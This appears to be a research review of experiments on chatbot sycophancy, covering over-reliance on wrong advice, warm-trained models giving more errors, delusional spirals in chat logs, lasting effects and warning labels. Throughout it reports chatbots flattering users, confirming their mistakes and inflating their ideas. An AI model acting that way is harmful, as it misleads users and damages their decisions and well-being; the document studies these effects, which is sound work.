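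Both chatbots ran on GPT‑4.1. A hidden language model with access to the planted errors read each student's messages and passed any misconceptions it identified to the chatbot. The less sycophantic chatbot generally corrected these misconceptions, while the other was instructed to support the student's beliefs, right or wrong.

With the less sycophantic chatbot, students achieved on average 49.3% of the possible improvement in the program's performance. With the sycophantic one, they achieved 4.8%, which is indistinguishable from no improvement. Results varied widely between students, but a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003).

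Students asked both chatbots similar questions and relied on both about equally often, but the quality of the advice they relied on differed. Bo and colleagues classified 47.4% of the time with the sycophantic chatbot as over-reliance, compared with 3% with the other. One student asked about a problem that the program didn't have, and the chatbot supplied irrelevant code to solve it. The student took this as a sign that they were on the right track and spent several more rounds trying to get the code to run.

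These figures don't show that sycophancy made the students more credulous. The researchers counted over-reliance only where the chatbot had confirmed a mistaken idea, and the less sycophantic chatbot rarely did that, so its users had few opportunities to over-rely. The performance gap is also probably larger than the one a company could achieve by making its chatbot less sycophantic, since an ordinary chatbot has no helper that already knows the answers.

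Only seven of the 24 students described a difference related to sycophancy, such as one chatbot being more agreeable. Five others mentioned things like formatting or tone, and 12 noticed no difference. Some blamed themselves. For example, one thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternatives because their questions hadn't been open enough. On average, students rated the two chatbots about equally reliable and helpful, so a questionnaire about trust would not have revealed the damage.

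People can say they trust a chatbot less even when it is right. One student insisted that a program did not have a certain fault, rejected the less sycophantic chatbot's correct explanation, and gave it a low score for reliability because it had disagreed.

To test whether a friendly manner makes people follow more bad advice, researchers have to give everyone the same amount of it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) did this with 199 people who answered six hard multiple-choice questions. A chatbot suggested the right answer to three questions and a wrong answer to the other three. It answered some participants plainly and gave others the same answers in warmer language, with emojis, always beginning with "Amazing question!" Praising every question this way is a mild form of flattery. Participants could look up whatever they liked, and a browser extension recorded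 the pages they visited.

The warm style roughly doubled the odds that a participant would choose the chatbot's wrong answer (p = 0.03). It may have increased agreement in general, because the estimated effect was almost as large when the chatbot was right, though less certain (p = 0.057). When the chatbot was wrong, warmth did not detectably reduce the number of correct answers people gave. Warmth could increase agreement without reducing correct answers because each question had four options, so someone who rejected the chatbot's answer could still pick another wrong one.

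Yazan and colleagues found no sign that participants checked the warm chatbot's answers less. Checking depended mainly on the person. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for every question and 63 for none, and people who trusted chatbots in general were less likely to visit them. A habit of checking may therefore matter more than the chatbot's tone, although people who visited more websites were not detectably more accurate. The questions were hard partly because online sources disagreed.

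The same three researchers found a different effect when the chatbot argued a case. In Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang's *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), 407 people in the United Kingdom read about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants approved or rejected this budget. They then asked questions of an assistant that gave everyone the same prepared arguments against the experts. Warm versions praised the questions and used emojis. Personalized versions explained the arguments with examples from the participant's work, studies or hobbies.

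The plain assistant reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone or personalization alone made the reduction about 7 points smaller on a 100-point scale, but an assistant with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither warmth nor personalization changed what people decided. With every version, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget then rejected it. Stated trust wasn't detectably affected either.

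Warmth made people agree more with a chatbot answering quiz questions and less with one arguing against experts. Perhaps praise looks more like a tactic when it comes with an argument. Yazan and colleagues suggest something similar, among other explanations, such as emojis making the assistant seem less competent, but they tested none of them. The flood experiment had no right answer, so it couldn't measure whether people followed wrong advice. Every participant heard the counterarguments from an AI, so the many changed decisions may show how people respond to hearing the other side rather than a special deference to chatbots.

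Warmth can also make a chatbot give more bad advice. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) further trained five language models, including GPT‑4o, on real conversations whose answers they had rewritten to sound warmer. They then tested the original and warm versions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

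The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London."

Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on blunt versions of the same answers. Depending on the test, the blunt models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. Except for the smallest model, the warm versions also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. These results suggest that training for warmth changed the models' answers more than their abilities. All five models date from 2024, and newer ones may handle the conflict between warmth and accuracy better.

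If training a chatbot for warmth makes it wrong more often, people will accept more wrong answers even if they don't rely on it any more than before. Suppose a user accepts 80% of a chatbot's answers, whether they are right or wrong. If 15 answers in 100 are wrong, she accepts 12 wrong ones. If training for warmth raises the number of wrong answers to 22, she accepts about 18, which is about 50% more.

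The next table shows how the results differ by measure. A dash means that the experiment did not measure the effect.

| Experiment | Stated trust | Following advice | Following wrong advice | Returning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carro: blatant agreement | Lower | Lower | – | Lower, measured together with following |
| Sun and Wang: agreement | Higher if neutral, lower if effusive | – | – | Same pattern, as an intention |
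| Bo and colleagues: agreement | No clear difference | No clear difference | Much higher | – |
| Yazan and colleagues: warmth, quiz | – | No clear difference | Higher | – |
| Yazan and colleagues: warmth, flood budget | No clear difference | No clear difference | – | – |

### Whether demand will bring more flattery

Cheng and colleagues warn that if people prefer and trust sycophantic models, companies will have an incentive to make them. In their experiment, people were more willing to return to the endorsing chatbot than to the critical one. A majority of participants in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* also chose the sycophantic chatbot from three styles, mainly because it made them feel understood.

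But making an ordinary chatbot more sycophantic did not improve people's ratings of it in experiments by Conlon and Schwardmann and by Naveed and Fain. These results are compatible because the studies compared sycophantic chatbots with different alternatives. Approval could rise steeply between a critical chatbot and an ordinary one, then level off or fall as the chatbot becomes more sycophantic.

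Measurements by Naveed and Fain suggest why it might level off. They had the model comment on arguments, poems and mathematical work, with and without a remark from the user, such as saying they "really like" the work. Among comparisons that weren't ties, the remark made feedback more positive in 94.7% for the ordinary chatbot, 90.4% for the strongly sycophantic version and 65.2% for the version that put accuracy first. On this test, the ordinary chatbot had almost no room to become more sycophantic, as one would expect if developers had already trained it towards answers that people like.

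Other tests left more room for sycophancy to increase. On a set of questions about language research, the ordinary chatbot sided with the user's stated view 71.7% of the time and the strongly sycophantic one 89.5%, where 50% would be neutral. Users didn't approve of the sycophantic chatbot any more than the ordinary one, so it seems they either didn't notice the extra agreement or didn't value it.

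How flattery affects reliance probably also depends on what people want from the conversation. Someone who asks for personal advice may mainly want to feel understood, and a sycophantic chatbot gives her that. When people have money at stake in a decision, as in many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, they have more use for information, and extra encouragement leaves less room for it.

The evidence therefore gives little support to the prediction that demand will make chatbots increasingly flattering. Conlon and Schwardmann also found no significant trend in flattery since 2024 when they compared commercial models. Demand may still keep flattery at its present level, because a company that reduces it risks annoying its users. In Naveed and Fain's experiment, satisfaction averaged 4.41 out of 5 with the ordinary chatbot and 3.76 with the one that put accuracy first.

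That penalty may not be inevitable. In the debugging experiment, the less sycophantic chatbot constantly corrected its users, yet they enjoyed it about as much as the sycophantic one. They also felt, correctly, that it had helped them improve their programs more. In an example reply given by Bo and colleagues, it calls the user's idea great before correcting it. A friendly correction may reduce users' approval of a company's chatbot much less than a blunt one does, at least when better advice soon helps them with a task. But the experiment had only 24 students, so it could have missed a moderate difference in enjoyment.

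Nearly all of these preferences come from ratings after a single session, so they don't show which chatbot people would still be using, or paying for, a year later. Average ratings can also hide opposite preferences. One student in Bo and colleagues' study said that agreement made chatbots less believable and that a rude one would be better, while another found a warm tone encouraging. A company that adjusts its chatbot to each user could give more flattery only to the people who reward it, even if the average user wants no more.

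## How long the effects last

Most experiments on flattering chatbots are over within an hour, but people may consult a chatbot about their lives for years. In that time, a small effect could build up, level off, or fade as the praise becomes familiar. The main evidence on how the effect changes over time comes from a three-week study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. There is only indirect evidence on what happens after people stop using the chatbot.

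### Three weeks of agreement

The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. People with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it, four a week, each at least seven turns long. They picked from 16 personal topics, which the researchers built around questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Uncritical support can do harm in conversations like these, so the effects are probably larger than they would be for someone who mostly asks about recipes and spreadsheets.

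All three chatbots ran on GPT‑4o. To make one neutral, the researchers had a language model remove any validating words from its replies. An ordinary chatbot would have been more flattering than the neutral one, so someone who switches from an ordinary chatbot to a sycophantic one should expect a smaller change than the study measured.

The table shows how people who used the sycophantic chatbot differed from those who used the neutral one.

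| Outcome | Difference (Cohen's d) | Clearly more than chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards the chatbot over friends and family for advice | 0.19 higher | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |
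| Rating oneself above the people one knows | 0.11 higher | No (p = 0.08) |

People who used the sycophantic chatbot still slightly preferred friends and family for advice, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale. Their satisfaction with their social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The researchers had listed satisfaction in advance as an exploratory measure rather than a main test, so this result needs repeating before anyone relies heavily on it.

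The drop in satisfaction may come from an unfavourable comparison with the chatbot. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, while the difference in the sycophantic group was only 0.13 points. In the researchers' statistical model, this narrower gap accounts for about 41% of the drop in satisfaction. However, they didn't randomly vary how understood people felt, so something else could have caused both changes.

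In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, the researchers tested the alternative that complaining about a friend to an agreeable chatbot makes people think worse of the friend. After a single conversation, users of the sycophantic chatbot blamed the friend no more than users of the neutral one did, and were no worse at seeing the friend's point of view. This fits the possibility that criticism, more than endorsement, produced the difference in Cheng and colleagues' conflict experiments, though blaming someone else isn't quite the same as feeling in the right.

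The results on self-image are the most relevant to flattery, and they are mostly null. Unlike the short political conversations in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues, twelve conversations with a sycophantic chatbot did not detectably inflate people's self-ratings compared with a neutral chatbot. With about 340 people in each group, the study could have missed an effect smaller than about d = 0.2. The sycophantic chatbot mainly affirmed people's views and reasoning, and one that kept telling them how gifted they were might have had more effect.

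People's certainty about their opinions stayed flat or fell slightly over the three weeks. After each session, users of the sycophantic chatbot were more certain than users of the challenging one, but no more certain than users of the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot did report stronger intentions to act on its advice.

Of the measures taken after each session, only participants' feeling of being understood by the chatbot grew. It grew in both the neutral and sycophantic groups, but faster in the sycophantic group, even though neither chatbot had any memory of earlier conversations. Some of the growth therefore seems to come from talking to any reasonably attentive chatbot, and agreement adds to it.

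### Why friends might suffer by comparison

Three of the paper's shorter experiments help explain these results. In the first, 228 people described a personal problem and rated how important different kinds of support would be, either from someone close to them or from a chatbot. They wanted much more emotional support from people than from chatbots (d = 0.77), and more recognition of their strengths (d = 0.64). They wanted about the same amount of information from both.

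Another 391 people then discussed a problem with a chatbot. They felt that the sycophantic version gave more emotional support (d = 0.54) and recognition (d = 0.73) than the neutral one, but no more information. Emotional support and recognition are what people usually seek from friends.

In the third experiment, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, discussed a problem with a chatbot, and then imagined raising it with that person. Those who had used the sycophantic chatbot expected to have to work slightly harder to make themselves understood (d = 0.18) and were more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26). Nobody checked whether they later had the conversation. In the three-week study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot spent about as much time with others as those who used the neutral one, so any reluctance didn't lead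 them to withdraw noticeably.

Many people would still choose the sycophantic chatbot. In the last of the five studies, 500 people talked with each of the three chatbots, in random order and without labels, then chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic one got 54.6% of the choices, compared with about 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were no more likely than the others to say the chatbot they chose gave the most useful advice. But each conversation lasted only three turns, so the choices reflect first impressions.

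### The charm wears off faster than the attachment

First impressions of a friendly chatbot can be misleading, as Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) showed in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, a trial with 2,028 British adults. Participants talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or government policy. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to increase or decrease relationship-seeking behavior, such as joking, claiming feelings or expressing interest in the user.

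This trial came close to testing flattery. In tests over a slightly wider range of settings than participants used, the same adjustment raised the model's sycophancy score from 36.9% to 88.6%. But the trial can't separate the effect of this sycophancy from that of the jokes and the claims to have feelings.

At first, participants found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the colder ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, as people found the friendly versions slightly less engaging and the cold ones more so. Companies that train chatbots on users' immediate ratings may therefore overestimate how much people will value friendliness a month later.

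Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. Users of relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points sadder on average, and their sadness grew slightly faster. Most of the growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose access, so it may partly reflect the ordinary sadness of something ending.

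About 23% of participants came to like the chatbot less while becoming sadder to leave it, which Kirk and colleagues regard as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one additional person shows this pattern for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a colder one, though the evidence for this figure is modest (p = 0.025, one-sided test). Four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot had no detectable effect on participants' emotional or social health.

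One result from the British trial seems to contradict the three-week American study. Users in the American study felt more understood by the chatbot as the weeks went on, but in the British trial this feeling declined, and it declined fastest with the relationship-seeking versions. This may be because the British measure also covered feeling connected to the chatbot, and because half of the participants talked about policy, which reveals less about them. Another possible reason is that the American study's sycophantic chatbot simply took users' side, whereas a chatbot that claims to have feelings may come to seem false. Neither explanation has direct support, so it would be rash to assume that people always feel more understood by a flattering chatbot the longer they use it.

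In the British trial, giving the chatbot access to earlier conversations, which the chatbots in the American study lacked, made little difference to how people felt about it. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Tailored to you*, in which 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some of the chatbots had access to previous sessions, some had a summary of the user's answers to a long questionnaire, and some had no information about the user. Changes in how close people felt to the chatbot, and how useful they found it, came more from repeated use than from personalization. But the researchers didn't set out to make any of these chatbots flatter people, and flattery that draws on a user's history could be harder to dismiss.

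### Why the last day of a study is not enough

No published experiment appears to have followed people after they stopped using a flattering chatbot. In the three-week study, the researchers took every measurement during the conversations or at the end of the final week. The results therefore show an effect under continued exposure, but not whether any of it would remain a month later.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose each evening's praise raises the café owner's estimate of her daily customers by a, and a share r of the accumulated excess survives until the next evening. If the praise continues for long enough, the excess settles at

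excess = a / (1 − r)

If praise adds four customers to her estimate each evening and half of the excess disappears overnight, she ends up expecting eight too many. She also ends up expecting eight too many if praise adds only 0.8 customers each evening and a tenth of the excess disappears overnight. A researcher who measures her estimate on the last evening would get the same result in both cases. But a week after she stops, the excess is close to zero in the first case and nearly four customers in the second.

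How quickly the effect builds up may indicate how long it lasts. In the fast-fading case, the excess reaches 7.5 customers after four evenings, while in the slow-fading one it takes almost four weeks. The American participants' shift towards the chatbot as an adviser appeared early and then held steady, which looks more like the fast case. If the model is right, the shift might disappear within days of the last conversation. But it's also possible that people changed their minds once and more agreement added nothing, in which case the shift could last.

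To test whether the effects last, researchers could repeat the three-week study, then take away the chatbots and question everyone a month later. But most participants probably have a chatbot of their own, and if they kept using it, the researchers would be measuring the effect of switching to an ordinary level of flattery.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked more than 30 AI assistants for 625 regular ChatGPT users, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. During the two weeks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and its members saw more people in person. Two weeks after the block ended, they were still less lonely than the other group, by 0.16 standard deviations. But they also reported using AI less, so a continuing change in habits may explain the difference.

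Most of these users relied on ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some of those who gave it up asked friends or colleagues instead. AI may therefore reduce contact with other people whether or not it flatters its users. Comparing a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one can't detect this, because both could be replacing the same conversations.

### How fast persuasion fades

The longest follow-up of a conversation with AI comes from a study of political persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had language models and humans, from ordinary online workers to world-champion debaters, argue for positions on British policy. The written conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people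 who had chatted to an AI about something unrelated.

In September 2026, 2,782 of these people rated the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The table gives the average effects in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals for the later ones.

| Persuader | Straight after | 5 to 10 months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) |
| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) |

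About a seventh of the AI models' effect remained, which is notable for a single conversation, especially as people had months to hear the other side. An effect on behaviour did not last as well. In another of the experiments, an AI model persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than professional fundraisers did. When the same people received another £1 about four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect from either the AI model or the fundraisers.

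Hackenburg and colleagues had not planned the follow-up when they registered the experiments, and they measured each person only once after the delay, so opinions may have drifted back gradually over the months or returned most of the way in the first week. If influence takes months to fade, a conversation with a chatbot every few weeks could sustain it, but if it fades in days, the user would need to hear the flattery almost constantly.

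### Whether flattery would fade in the same way

Flattery's effect on people's conclusions could well fade in the same way. In the persuasion experiments, conversations with more factual claims changed opinions more. Flattering chatbots also seem to influence conclusions more through the arguments they select than through their compliments. The café owner may forget about the 300 cyclists who pass the site, and her estimate may then drift back. If she opens the café, she can also check her estimate by counting her customers.

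A compliment's effect on her opinion of herself could last longer through belief perseverance, since she can probably remember occasions that support it. She is also less likely to hear the opposing case. Newspapers regularly criticize government policies, but few people will volunteer that her judgment of the market is ordinary.

On the other hand, the owner has had decades to form an opinion of her own abilities, and a few compliments may not shift it for long. She has a settled view to return to, unlike someone who had never thought much about a policy before a researcher asked. Self-ratings showed no detectable change after three weeks, which fits this explanation better than a slow build-up of vanity.

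The persuasion study also doesn't show what happens to praise that people dismissed when they heard it. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and gave them no particular reason for doubt, so a sleeper effect had little chance to appear.

For many users the effects may have little time to fade, because the chatbot praises them again the next day, much as colleagues probably kept praising the flattered chief executives. Praise might also become less effective with repetition, as the engaging manner of the relationship-seeking chatbots did. But even when people no longer notice a compliment, they can still accept the assessment it contains.

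Flattery can also have lasting effects after the user stops believing it, if they acted on it in the meantime. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT‑4o for 20 minutes and questioned them again two to three weeks later. Of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's advice, as did 59.5% of a comparison group who had talked about their hobbies. People followed advice about serious matters about as often as advice about trivial ones.

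The study relied on participants' own reports and did not compare more and less flattering chatbots. The researchers found no lasting difference in well-being between the groups. Still, the results suggest that many users act on a single conversation within weeks. If the café owner signs a five-year lease in that time, she will still owe rent after her confidence returns to normal.

The British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots came closer to testing whether effects fade. A separate group of 1,506 people had one conversation with a chatbot and answered questions a month later, with no sessions in between. The relationship-seeking versions had no detectable effect on how likely these people thought they were to seek companionship from AI (1.3 points out of 100, p = 0.51). Among people who had used such a chatbot for four weeks, the effect was 5.8 points. However, the researchers asked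 the single-conversation group about companionship only at the end of the month, so an early effect may have faded or there may never have been one. They questioned the four-week group on its last day and did not follow up.

### Heavy users

Averages over hundreds of participants may miss the people whom flattery affects most. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) looked for heavy users in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and varied the topic of conversation and whether participants spoke or typed. The people who used it most ended the month more emotionally dependent on it and socializing less.

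The study does not establish that heavy use caused the dependence, because participants decided for themselves how far to go beyond five minutes. Someone who was already withdrawing from friends might have talked to ChatGPT more as a result. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who signed up finished the study, and those who dropped out may have differed from those who stayed. The researchers did not vary how much ChatGPT flattered people, so the study can't connect the dependence to flattery.

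Phang and colleagues also used software to look for emotional content in the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over up to three months. Most of these users had few emotional conversations, and the amount hardly changed over time. A small group accounted for a large share of the emotional conversations, and for some of these users, the proportion of their conversations with emotional content rose. If flattery has serious long-term effects, they may be concentrated in a group like this. An experiment with 340 people per condition might include only a handful of such users.

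### Chat logs from people who developed delusions

The most severe reported harms involve delusions, which are beliefs that a person keeps even when the evidence contradicts them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 people, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands within a few months. Several came to believe that they had made scientific breakthroughs such as faster-than-light travel, or that their chatbot was conscious. One of the 19 died by suicide.

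The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy. In 37.5% of them, the chatbot attributed great importance to the user or the user's ideas. One user was told that an insight was the sort of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions. The researchers also counted messages that summarized what the user had just said, as good listeners often do, so the overall figure is less striking than it sounds.

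We can't tell from these logs how common such cases are. The researchers found the nineteen cases through a support group, news coverage and word of mouth, and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusions. To calculate a rate, they would also need to know how many people used chatbots in a similar way without coming to harm.

The logs also cannot establish that sycophancy caused the delusions, because there is no comparison group of people who had equally long and personal conversations without becoming deluded. If chatbots flattered those people just as much, the high percentage would do little to explain why these 19 became ill. The delusions could also have prompted the flattery, since a user who claims to have overturned physics gives a chatbot more opportunity for extravagant praise than someone planning a holiday. Some participants may have been developing delusions before the conversations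 began, and the researchers had no medical diagnoses to check this against.

The same problem affects a finding about conversation length. After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as after other messages. They also tended to last longer after the chatbot told users their ideas were very important. Such messages may keep people talking, but people who are already absorbed in a conversation are also more likely to receive them.

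The logs do record in detail what chatbots wrote to people in this state. In many exchanges, the chatbot restates a user's idea, enlarges it and tells the user how much it matters. This resembles the feedback that Chandra and colleagues simulated. That process is therefore a plausible explanation for some of these cases, and the logs show that it can continue over thousands of messages. Where the researchers could identify the model, most conversations were with GPT‑4o, so the logs are weak evidence of how often newer models do the same.

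The way the researchers found participants also limits what we can learn from the logs about how long such beliefs last. Most people who volunteer for a study of chatbot harm have presumably come to see their experience as harmful, or have relatives who do. Someone who still believed a chatbot had helped her discover a new physics would have little reason to take part.

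## Whether recognizing the flattery removes its influence

Some users notice a chatbot's flattery on their own and complain about it online. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for 73 words related to sycophancy. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025.

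### How users notice, and what they do next

Many users recognized flattery by its wording, such as a reply that opened by calling an ordinary question beautiful or phenomenal. Others tested for it. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up deliberately suggested weak business ideas and found that it supported them all. Some put the same request to another chatbot, and some noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer when they phrased the question differently. These tests are more useful than looking for gushing language because they can also detect agreement that comes without obvious praise.

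Noticing the flattery did not always make people resist it. By a rough count of emotional words, about 10% of the discussions were positive about sycophancy or related behaviour, and about 9.5% were negative. Some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma valued the affirmation and said it had helped them. Friestad and Wright's theory allows for this, since a listener can recognize a tactic and choose not to resist it because it suits her.

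Users who did object often changed the chatbot's instructions, a subject that came up in about 8% of the discussions. This can make a chatbot less sycophantic. When Naveed and Fain told their model to put accuracy before agreement, it sided with the user's stated view on 54.8% of the questions about language research, down from 71.7%. But the instruction changed the chatbot's behavior, so the result doesn't show whether users can resist a sycophantic chatbot.

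Other users switched to a competitor, stopped discussing personal matters with AI or ignored the praise. One had learned to skip the compliments. Skipping them avoids praise like "What a brilliant plan!" but not a slanted selection of facts in the next paragraph, which is probably the greater danger to the user's judgment.

ChatGPT's praise had convinced another user that a project would succeed. When the user learned that the chatbot tended to please people, they lost all motivation and gave up the project. Recognizing the flattery removed its influence in this case, and may have led the user to overcorrect.

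People who never notice flattery don't post about it, so the forum's posts can't be used to estimate how many people notice it. In the debugging experiment by Bo and colleagues, half of the students noticed no difference between a highly sycophantic chatbot and a less sycophantic one, even though they used both in the same session.

### Feeling persuaded and being persuaded

In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) give a reason to doubt that users can detect a chatbot's influence by asking themselves how persuasive it was. They asked 616 people in the United Kingdom whether feminism had gone too far, on a scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Most participants then spoke with GPT‑4o for up to 12 minutes, while a control group only recorded their own views. The model either maintained one of the two positions or had no assigned position.

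Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model took that side, but only 0.38 points towards "too far" when it took the other side. Yet they found the model about equally persuasive in both cases.

A second language model then judged whether each conversation was sycophantic. Participants rated the sycophantic conversations as more persuasive, but these conversations didn't detectably change their opinions more than the others did. So users may overestimate the influence of flattering conversations and underestimate that of less flattering ones.

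The evidence about sycophancy is weak, however. Between 87% and 98% of the conversations counted as sycophantic, depending on the model's position, which left only about 40 non-sycophantic ones for comparison. The 95% confidence interval for sycophancy's effect on opinion runs from about −0.5 to 0.4 points, so the true effect could be as large as that of arguing "too far". Frantzi and colleagues also didn't assign sycophancy at random, so the model may have been more sycophantic with people who were already agreeable.

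### Four versions of a chat window

The most direct test of a warning about sycophancy comes from several of the researchers who ran the conflict experiments. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real dispute from their own lives, such as one about excluding someone. Every participant talked to the same version of GPT‑4o, which had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Only the banner above the chat differed:

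- *No label.* The window had no banner.
- *AI label.* The banner read "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- *Sycophancy label.* The banner identified the chatbot as AI and added: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- *Harm label.* This was the sycophancy label plus a sentence about harm to people's relationships and well-being.

The banner stayed on screen throughout the conversation, in which each participant wrote eight messages. Participants then rated the chatbot, how right they had been, and how willing they were to repair the relationship.

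The two explicit labels made people think slightly less of the chatbot. They lowered trust in its morals by 0.18 and 0.16 standard deviations, and each lowered trust in its performance by 0.11. People who saw them also considered the chatbot less objective and were less willing to use it again, but they felt just as understood, validated and cared for as people who had seen no label. The AI label had no detectable effect on any of these ratings.

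The next table shows how each label changed people's judgments of the dispute, compared with no label. The figures are Cohen's d with 95% confidence intervals. If a label helped, the first number should be negative and the second positive.

| Label | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| AI | −0.05 (−0.15 to 0.06) | 0.03 (−0.08 to 0.14) |
| Sycophancy | −0.08 (−0.19 to 0.03) | 0.06 (−0.05 to 0.17) |
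| Harm | −0.09 (−0.20 to 0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to 0.09) |

None of these effects is clearly different from zero. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that labels change how people see a sycophantic chatbot but do not reduce its influence, and so may give a false sense of protection.

### What the labels might still have done

The results don't rule out a small benefit as firmly as that conclusion suggests. Before collecting the data, Ibrahim and colleagues decided that a benefit below d = 0.15 would be too small to matter. They would count a label as ineffective only if the confidence interval excluded any larger benefit. By this rule, the harm label did not meaningfully increase willingness to repair. But both explicit labels could have reduced people's feeling of being in the right by more than 0.15, and the sycophancy label could have increased willingness to repair by more than that.

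The explicit labels also had effects of nearly the same size on perception and influence. They lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11, which was statistically significant, and the feeling of being in the right by 0.08 or 0.09, which was not. To show that labels affect perception more than influence, the researchers would have to compare the two effects directly.

Averaged across the two explicit labels, the effect on how much people felt they were in the right was about −0.085, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.18 to 0.01 if the four groups were equal in size. The labels may well have helped a little, but with an effect this small, a randomly chosen person who had seen a label would feel less in the right than one who hadn't only about 52% of the time. Detecting such an effect with 80% probability would require about 2,200 people in each group, compared with about 650 here.

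A small benefit is disappointing only if there was much influence to remove. All the participants used a sycophantic chatbot and rated their conduct only after the conversation, so the experiment couldn't measure how far the chatbot had moved them. In the earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues, people who discussed their own conflicts with an endorsing chatbot felt more in the right than those whose chatbot criticized them, by about d = 0.6. A label with an effect of 0.085 would close about a seventh of that gap. But an unknown part of the gap arose because the critical chatbot made people doubt themselves, and a warning about flattery shouldn't be expected to do that.

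Suppose a woman who has fallen out with her sister rates herself 5.0 out of 7 before talking to the chatbot and 5.2 afterward. If she discounts its support perfectly, her rating should return to 5.0, not fall to 4.2, the rating of someone who has just been through eight rounds of criticism. Judging by how widely ratings varied in the earlier experiment, a shift of 0.2 points corresponds to a d of about 0.12. Even if a label removed that whole shift, its effect could easily have gone undetected.

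People can also see a label without recognizing flattery. Some participants may not have read the banner, or may have stopped noticing it after the first message. Others may have accepted that the chatbot tends to agree with people who are wrong, but concluded that it was agreeing with them because they were right. The wording makes this easy because it describes what the chatbot may do when users are wrong, but doesn't help them work out whether they are. The simulated user who resisted most spirals also knew that her chatbot might be sycophantic, but she could use its answers to estimate how often it was.

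People who had seen an explicit label were less willing to return to the chatbot, by 0.15 and 0.11 standard deviations. This effect on reliance may matter more than it seems to after a single conversation. If people did use the chatbot less, they would hear less flattery over the following months, even if the label did not improve their judgment that day.

### A warning that halved persuasion

In experiments on politics, a short warning worked much better. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans talk to a chatbot meant to change their views. Some first read a few sentences explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may present only one side of an issue.

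In the first study, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT‑4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. The warning reduced the change in their attitudes by 48.1% on average (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%), and the reduction did not clearly vary between topics.

The second study also tested a more specific warning, which added that this chatbot had been instructed to persuade the participant and in which direction. It reduced the chatbot's influence by 3.50 points on a 100-point scale, hardly more than the 3.23 points for the general warning alone. Each estimate has a margin of error of more than 3 points, so the specific warning could still have a moderate advantage.

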